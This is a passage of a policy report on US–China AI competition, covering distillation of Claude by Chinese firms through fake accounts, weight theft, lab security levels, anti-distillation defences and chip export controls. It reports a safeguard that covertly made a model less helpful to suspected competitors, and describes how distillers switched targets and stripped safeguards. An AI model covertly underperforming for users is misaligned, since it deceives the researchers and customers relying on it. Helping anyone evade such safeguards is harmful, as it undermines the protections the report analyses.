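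Some developers already have goals beyond using AI in factories and hospitals. Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Chinese developers also face many domestic competitors. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while mainly three companies compete at the American frontier. In the racing models, having that many close rivals would usually reduce safety.

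### Is any country offering itself as a lightly regulated base?

Several countries advertise light rules, but none has become a refuge for frontier developers. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties, and the government says it wants Japan to be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. Australia relies on voluntary principles. South Korea is stricter. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for the largest models, though the government promised at least a year without fines.

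The Gulf states come closest to offering a base for developers who want to avoid regulation, because they have cheap energy, state money for data centres and few AI rules. The United Arab Emirates has no general AI law. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would allow foreign governments and companies to run data centres on Saudi soil under another country's law. An American company could then operate there under American rules, but the arrangement could also attract developers from countries with hardly any AI rules. Both states depend on American chips, which come with American conditions, and their own models, such as Abu Dhabi's Falcon series, are well behind the frontier. Developers that moved there would also remain subject to European laws and the laws of American states.

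For European governments, the lightly regulated rival is the United States, which has no federal law on frontier safety.

### How far "unconstrained" is accurate

| Constraint | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before public release | Required for services at home | Not required |
| Political content | Strict rules, with tests | Almost no legal limits |
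| Published plan for catastrophic risks | Voluntary and rare | Required of large developers in California |
| Outside tests for dangerous capabilities | Voluntary | Voluntary, but common at the leading companies |
| Legal limits on training speed | None | None |
| Chips and capital | Scarce | Plentiful |

Chinese developers face constraints on public chatbots, political content and chips. They are nearly unconstrained on catastrophic risks, where they have guidance and promises but few duties. American developers have more duties of this kind, but complying with the state laws takes them little time, so repealing those laws would do little to help them keep ahead of China. A legal limit on the speed of training could erode that lead, because nothing in Chinese law would hold Chinese developers to the same pace.

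## How followers copy the leader: distillation, theft and open release

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier with fewer chips and much less money, partly because following costs less than leading. A follower that knows which approach worked can skip many of the failed experiments the leader paid for. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering could solve much harder problems. OpenAI kept its method secret, but DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later.

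Waiting also reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Better methods halved that amount about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. On that trend, a follower eight months behind needs half the compute that the leader used, provided it learns of the same improvements.

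### Papers, published weights and hired staff

A follower who gets an idea from a research paper still needs chips, data and engineers who can make it work in a very large model. China has many such engineers. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at a leading AI conference in 2025, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). How much time a paper saves depends on how close the reader already was to the idea. American frontier companies now keep much of their know-how as trade secrets, while Chinese companies publish more of theirs. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising, in open models, the large "mixture of experts" design, which saves compute by using only the most relevant parameters at each step. American developers may now learn as much from Chinese papers as Chinese developers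 learn from American ones.

Open weights give the follower a finished model. The follower still needs chips to run the model and some more to adapt it, but it saves all the time it would have spent reaching that level, though it gets no help in going further. DeepSeek built small versions of R1 this way, starting from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Qwen.

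Since the best open-weight models are now Chinese, open release does little to help China catch up with the United States. It matters more for countries further behind. A European company can start from Kimi K3 instead of from nothing, though the model is too large for an ordinary computer and needs data-centre chips, almost all of which come from American firms, as Chris McGuire explained in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

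A company that hires a competitor's researchers gains knowledge that papers leave out, including which experiments failed. This is usually legal, and California law voids most agreements that would stop staff from joining a competitor. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI. A new employee can save a company months on a problem the old employer has solved, but brings no chips or data.

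### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a strong model (the teacher), keeps the good answers and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model through its paid interface, against the terms of service and often through fake accounts.

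The most useful thing to copy is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because it shows the student model how to reach the answer. In a test by Anthropic, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a public software engineering test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, as 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The 8.6-point difference is what the full reasoning adds over summaries. Calculating the total gain from distillation would also require the student's score before training.

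The follower must still supply a capable base model, which takes a very large training run on its own chips. McGuire therefore describes distillation as copying part of the training process. But the copying can start quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

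### The allegations of 2026

In February, OpenAI told House lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to the website Dear Hueman, which cites CNN. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

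The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger. They cover periods of different lengths, so a daily average is easier to compare:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
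| Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some for training. Z.AI mostly used Claude to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research on model design, which is closer to research assistance than to copying the model. Anthropic made the attributions and counts itself, and it has an interest in the findings because it favours strict chip controls on China.

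In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Bessent called such distillation "IP theft". On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation, which they said was the "core" of the companies' strategy and was probably known to Beijing. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure left out its earlier research and experiments.

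The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and its base model V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The dates conflict even if the agencies meant later updates of R1 and V3. The Fable 5 allegation is possible, but Anthropic launched that model on 9 June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5 could have helped only with about the last five weeks of work before the announcement.

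China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". It said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when it published its R1 research in Nature. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, although its web data would have included some AI-written text. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard practice begins. That is a fair question to ask Anthropic, which is paying $1.5 billion to settle claims that it used pirated books.

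### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Counts of exchanges measure what Chinese companies collected, but not how much it improved their models. The trend in capabilities does not show how much of the improvement came from copying either. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank that wants stronger defences, accepts that Chinese engineers have made real gains of their own and that benchmarks cannot separate these from copied ones.

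Kimi K3's weakness in hacking is a more specific clue. Claude's safeguards block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so if a model were trained on Claude's outputs, its training data would contain few examples of them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* takes this as support for the distillation charge. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by just as much on abstract reasoning and on CAISI's private software test, which safeguards do not block. The hacking weakness may be one of many on difficult tasks. McGuire notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes like Fable 5. This is better evidence that Claude's text got into the training data than of how much that text helped.

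Anthropic's new defences may provide the best test of whether distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy. If it is, Chinese models trained after autumn 2026 should fall further behind. But the US government tightened chip controls at about the same time, so either change could explain a wider gap.

### Stealing ideas and weights

Stealing an algorithmic idea gives a follower what it would learn from a published paper, but earlier. On RAND's historical trend, eight months of new ideas are equivalent to doubling compute, and 16 months to quadrupling it. The follower still needs chips, data and people able to use the ideas. It would also gain less than these full factors, because it would have found or read about some of the ideas anyway.

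Ideas are hard to guard because they are small enough for an employee to give away in a conversation, a conference talk or a glimpse of a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways ideas can leak, and the experts they consulted rated the ones that rely on people as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI secrets for China's benefit.

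Stolen weights help a follower more in the short run. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would need 8.6 months to match Claude Mythos Preview. A follower that stole the weights on launch day would have needed only enough chips to run the model, and could also have distilled it without limit and removed its safeguards. It would still have had to do its own training to build the next generation, though weights can reveal some of the ideas used to make them.

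The current debate about protecting weights uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each security level (SL) corresponds to the attackers a company should be able to keep out:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in routine operations |
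| SL5 | The most capable states, making the theft a top priority |

The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing security level 2 (SL2) and moving to SL3, with perhaps some SL4 measures at the most advanced. The speaker said that no such information is public, so this is an informed guess. It is consistent with Anthropic's statement when it tightened its security in May 2025. The company excluded state programmes that specifically target it from the threats it claimed to withstand. Current best practice does not reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. If these accounts are right, a determined Chinese intelligence operation could probably steal a frontier model, so a lead of eight months is less secure than it appears.

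### Defences and what they cost

Anthropic has published the most about identity checks and monitoring. It looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, asks suspicious users to prove who they are, blocks requests that try to extract Claude's reasoning, and shows summaries in place of the full reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates the reduction in harvested data at around 90 to 99 percent, but the company can count only the extraction it detects. If the same reduction applied to Alibaba's exchanges, Alibaba would still get 1.5 to 15 million in three months. Anthropic has found that a student model can improve significantly with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

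Measures against distillation also affect honest customers. Some developers have had to rewrite their software because they can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. The filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests, but a customer that sends a million requests a day could still lose several hundred. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. Summaries of a model's reasoning make it harder for outside researchers to check whether the model reasons honestly.

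Hidden countermeasures are worse for research. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that quietly made it less helpful for developing competing models, so a researcher whose experiment failed could not have known whether the idea or the safeguard was at fault. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. The three security agencies nonetheless recommend a similar approach, in which suspected distillers get subtly altered answers.

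Laboratories can also share what they detect, which matters because distillers move to the weakest target. Anthropic says Z.AI first tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Sharing account names and network addresses would make switching targets harder. But it would also give competitors information about customers, and a customer banned by mistake at one company could end up banned everywhere.

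The law offers less help. Existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. American copyright does not protect text written entirely by a machine, so the companies depend largely on terms of service that they can hardly enforce in China. Sanctions are possible, but the Commerce Department had already restricted Z.AI's purchases of American technology in January 2025, about 17 months before the campaigns that Anthropic describes. The administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese models such as Kimi K3. A ban would deny Chinese companies some revenue, but it would also hurt American users who want models they can run and modify themselves. McGuire would rather cut off the American computing power that Chinese companies need for the rest of training.

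Companies probably need their own government's help to prevent theft by states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to get laboratories to SL5. The highest levels of protection for ideas would require isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to hurt productivity more than guarding weights does, because research depends on the conversations they restrict. A country that adopted them to stop leaks could slow its own researchers considerably. The lower levels are much less burdensome and overlap with ordinary good practice, so there is little reason to delay them.

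Restricting a release is the simplest defence against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. But restriction also keeps some customers from using the best models and outside scientists from examining them. The developer loses sales, which pay for the next model.

### Would slowing the leader slow the follower?

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project argue that if American companies had to slow down, Chinese ones would slow down too, because China would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. A careful policy would therefore lose much less ground to China than people usually assume when they warn about falling behind.

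A small calculation shows when the claim holds. Suppose the follower's speed is u + kG, where u is its speed alone, G is the leader's lead, and k is how fast the follower absorbs what the leader already has. The leader is 440 points ahead and gains 55 points a month, roughly CAISI's figures for spring 2026, and the follower matches that speed. The leader then halves its speed to 27.5 points a month.

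| Follower's speed without copying | Points a month that copying adds at first | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0 | Gone after 16 months |
| 33 | 22 | Gone after 32 months |
| 11 | 44 | Settles at 165 points, or six months at the new pace |

The follower overtakes only if its speed without copying is higher than the leader's new speed. Even then, relying on copying delays overtaking, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. But in the first month after the cut it still gains almost 55 points, because it can copy from the whole existing lead.

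Nobody knows how fast China would progress without copying, so the claim is as uncertain as the role of distillation, which is disputed. By calling distillation the core of Chinese strategy, the security agencies have given one of the better arguments for an American slowdown, although the president opposes one. If Chinese progress comes mainly from Chinese research, the first row of the table is closer to the truth.

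The options Lifland and colleagues suggest for a slowdown include making companies spend most of their compute on serving customers and making them publish the code and results of their safety work. Both could give China more to copy, even as the frontier advances more slowly. A slowdown could also lead frustrated researchers to take their knowledge to companies abroad.

The claim would be false if defences were perfect, because a follower that could copy nothing would already be moving at its own speed. The leader would then have more freedom to slow down. In the last row of the table, it could slow to a fifth of its original pace and keep its entire lead.

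## How export controls on AI chips work

Advanced chips are easier to control than algorithmic ideas because they depend on a few firms, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside the processor, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that cannot make them needs a continuing supply.

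### Who needs a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled items by their technical properties. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. The strictest chip rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China. Since 2023 the rules have also covered companies headquartered in these places, so a Chinese company can't avoid them by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

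BIS decides on license applications together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. In practice, this is close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer and weigh each sale, often against published conditions. This gives the administration in office much more discretion.

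Most AI chips sold to foreign buyers never pass through the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. American export law still applies to many foreign-made goods, including those that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25% by value. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also applies to certain products made abroad with American technology or in a factory that relies on American equipment.

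Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and pays TSMC to manufacture it. No American company is a party to the sale, and the chip travels from Taiwan to China. But TSMC's factories use American machines and software, so TSMC needs an American licence to deliver the chip. TSMC has a strong reason to comply because it could not run those factories for long without American suppliers.

A manufacturer doesn't always know what a chip is for or who will end up with it. In 2024, investigators found processors made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI chips. American rules bar Huawei from buying these processors, but another company had ordered them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless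 they can show otherwise. They can do this if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be one.

### Total processing performance and the first redesign

The rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, so the formula multiplies speed by bit length to make speeds at different lengths comparable. It counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as manufacturers do. It excludes the gain from skipping zeros, which doubles the speeds listed in some sales brochures.

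Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. In 8-bit mode it performs 1,979 trillion, and the result is almost the same (15,832).

The first controls, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on essentially this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

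Nvidia then sold China the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had a slower connection between chips, at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 modified in a similar way. Both were legal and good for training, because engineers can partly make up for slow connections by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### Performance density and the H20

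A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with a second rule of the same name, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the connection test and added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the processor's area in square millimetres.

Without the density test, a company could have divided a powerful processor into several small ones and sold them together. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. Cut into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,956, safely under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets any one of these conditions:

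- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

For some of the weaker chips in these ranges, the exporter can notify BIS and go ahead if BIS does not object.

Nvidia designed the H20 to meet none of them. It uses the H100's large processor with much of the computing power disabled, and performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, which is 32 below the second threshold. Its density is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9, below the 3.2 in the third.

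The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads from memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. A model has to read its active parameters from memory for each word or part of a word it writes. If these parameters take up 40 gigabytes, the H20 can read them 100 times a second and the H100 only 84 times. The H20 may therefore answer faster when serving one user at a time. When a chip serves many users at once, they share each read, so the H100's extra computing power matters more. The H20 was a poor chip for training but a good one for deployment, and the 2023 thresholds did not take its memory into account.

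The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of their area. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, delivers about seven, and every stack then in production was over the limit. The foreign direct product rule also applies the control to the two South Korean makers. China could therefore not buy the memory it needed to build its own chips, but the limit applies only to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could go on shipping H20s there with HBM already attached.

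### Reversals in 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, and countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries were each limited to 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027, though trusted data-centre companies had ways to exceed the limit. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

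The diffusion rule would have made it harder for China to obtain chips through third countries, but it treated many friendly countries as risks. Only ten of the 27 EU members were in the top group. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS left it in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

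The administration also changed course on the H20 within a few months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a licence. The letter also covered other chips with similar memory or connection speeds. The published thresholds did not count those speeds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. In July, after Nvidia lobbied them, officials promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter.

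### Licensing the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's, in exchange for 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for such chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The manufacturers' published speeds show where that line falls:

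| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS set the limits just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which competes with the H200. Nvidia can't repeat its H20 strategy of designing a chip just under the limits, because the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

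The exporter has to show that American customers have enough supply, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the Chinese buyer must screen its customers so that banned organisations don't use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, which helps the government collect its 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips that come from Taiwan for testing are imports, and the administration imposed a 25% tariff on them at the same time.

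Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping them. The January policy still allowed the sales. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security concerns were "making major changes in our marketplace".

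### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until autumn 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could legally rent one abroad. Megaspeed International, for example, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The controls did not cover such remote access because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

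*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November, the day it was officially published. It largely keeps the old view of renting computing power and controls the chips instead. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country. This applies to data centres anywhere abroad, including those that take on such customers later. BIS reviews applications case by case. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

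A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones, or about 758 H100s or 333 B200s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to 32 million TPP. At 40% of full speed, a cluster at the threshold would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ 16-bit operations, the amount of training compute at which the American state safety laws begin to apply, or half as long in 8-bit arithmetic. The threshold therefore rules out unlicensed frontier training but allows smaller work. A Chinese company might still rent less than 12 million TPP at each of several unconnected sites, which would be awkward for one large training run but workable for answering customers' questions.

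Data centres that already supplied more than this to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the text of the rule, the 90 days apply to these data centres, though Johnson reported them as a deadline for companies with pending chip sales.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be passed on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Microsoft can therefore receive chips at a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company cannot. The same document makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to order advanced chips from TSMC, and formally repeals the diffusion rule.

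The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts chip rules and then consults other departments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department, told The Wall Street Journal that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". The dispute matters for how the rule will work because Commerce officials will process the licences.

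### Chip-making equipment, the Netherlands and Japan

Controls on finished chips matter less if China can make its own. So in October 2022, BIS also restricted exports of American equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. The United States could not do this well alone, because Chinese factories could still have bought many of the same kinds of machine from Tokyo Electron in Japan, and the most important machines came from ASML in the Netherlands.

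The Dutch government had never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Japan has required export licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023. Since that September, the Netherlands has required them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. It added two older immersion models a year later. Immersion machines print coarser lines than EUV machines, but a factory can get finer lines by exposing the same layer several times, which adds steps and defects.

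The December 2024 rule extended the American equipment controls to more foreign-made machines but exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. These allies therefore continued to decide on their own exports. They did not restrict everything the United States wanted, so Chinese factories could still buy some immersion machines and have existing ones repaired.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan American bill, would close these gaps. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). If they did not, the United States could impose the restrictions itself, including a ban on spare parts and servicing for machines already in China. These machines need regular maintenance, so the ban could reduce output from China's existing factories as well as from new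 ones.

The Dutch government and many members of parliament oppose the bill and insist that each country should decide its own export controls. ASML argues that a blockade would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines, as 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

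### Bills before Congress

Congress was close to enacting several of these proposals in early December 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released late on 8 December, contains the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Earlier that day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) had reported that the MATCH Act might be delayed. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

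The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review and block individual export licences for AI chips, much as it can with arms sales. A president could then no longer approve sales like those of the H200 without giving Congress a chance to block them.

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling by requiring a way to check where exported chips are. The options include inspections, statements from the companies and "ping" checks, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is less informative, because the network may simply be slow.

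The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

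Commerce would largely determine how strict the law is, since it would choose among the options. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March calls only for "periodic" inspections, which a smuggler could prepare for, and gives Commerce up to a year to introduce the first requirements. Location checks also can't show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass no matter who rented it.

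The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The act would give BIS direct power over remote access to chips, including rented ones. The November rule serves some of the same purpose, but it relies on controls over exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) also describes proposals to extend the time limit for bringing export-control cases from five years to ten, reward whistleblowers, and raise the maximum civil fine to the greater of $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction.

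## Whether chip controls have kept China behind

If chip controls work, China should have less compute than it would have had without them. Its models should then be weaker or arrive later, and its companies should be able to run fewer copies of them. China does have far less compute than the United States, but people disagree about how much of the gap comes from the controls and how much the gap has held Chinese AI back.

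### How much compute each country has

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as a little more than two H100s. The unit doesn't account for memory speed or software, which also affect how much work a chip does.

Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Epoch AI's chip counts give a similar figure. The shares in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million of these, and Epoch's central estimate is that another 660,000 were smuggled in, for a total of about 1.9 million. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has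 ended up in the United States. That share of the 22 million is about 16 million, or 8.5 times China's total.

The ratio depends heavily on the amount of smuggling, for which Epoch gives a wide range:

| Smuggled by end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | China's total | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 11 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 8.5 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 6 to 1 |

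Other estimates fall within this range. The customs data give China about 10% of the world's AI compute, a ratio of seven to one. Dan Wang also uses seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The shares in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), 77% and 12%, give a ratio of about six to one. "Nine to one" is therefore a reasonable estimate, but on the high side.

### Smuggled and rented chips

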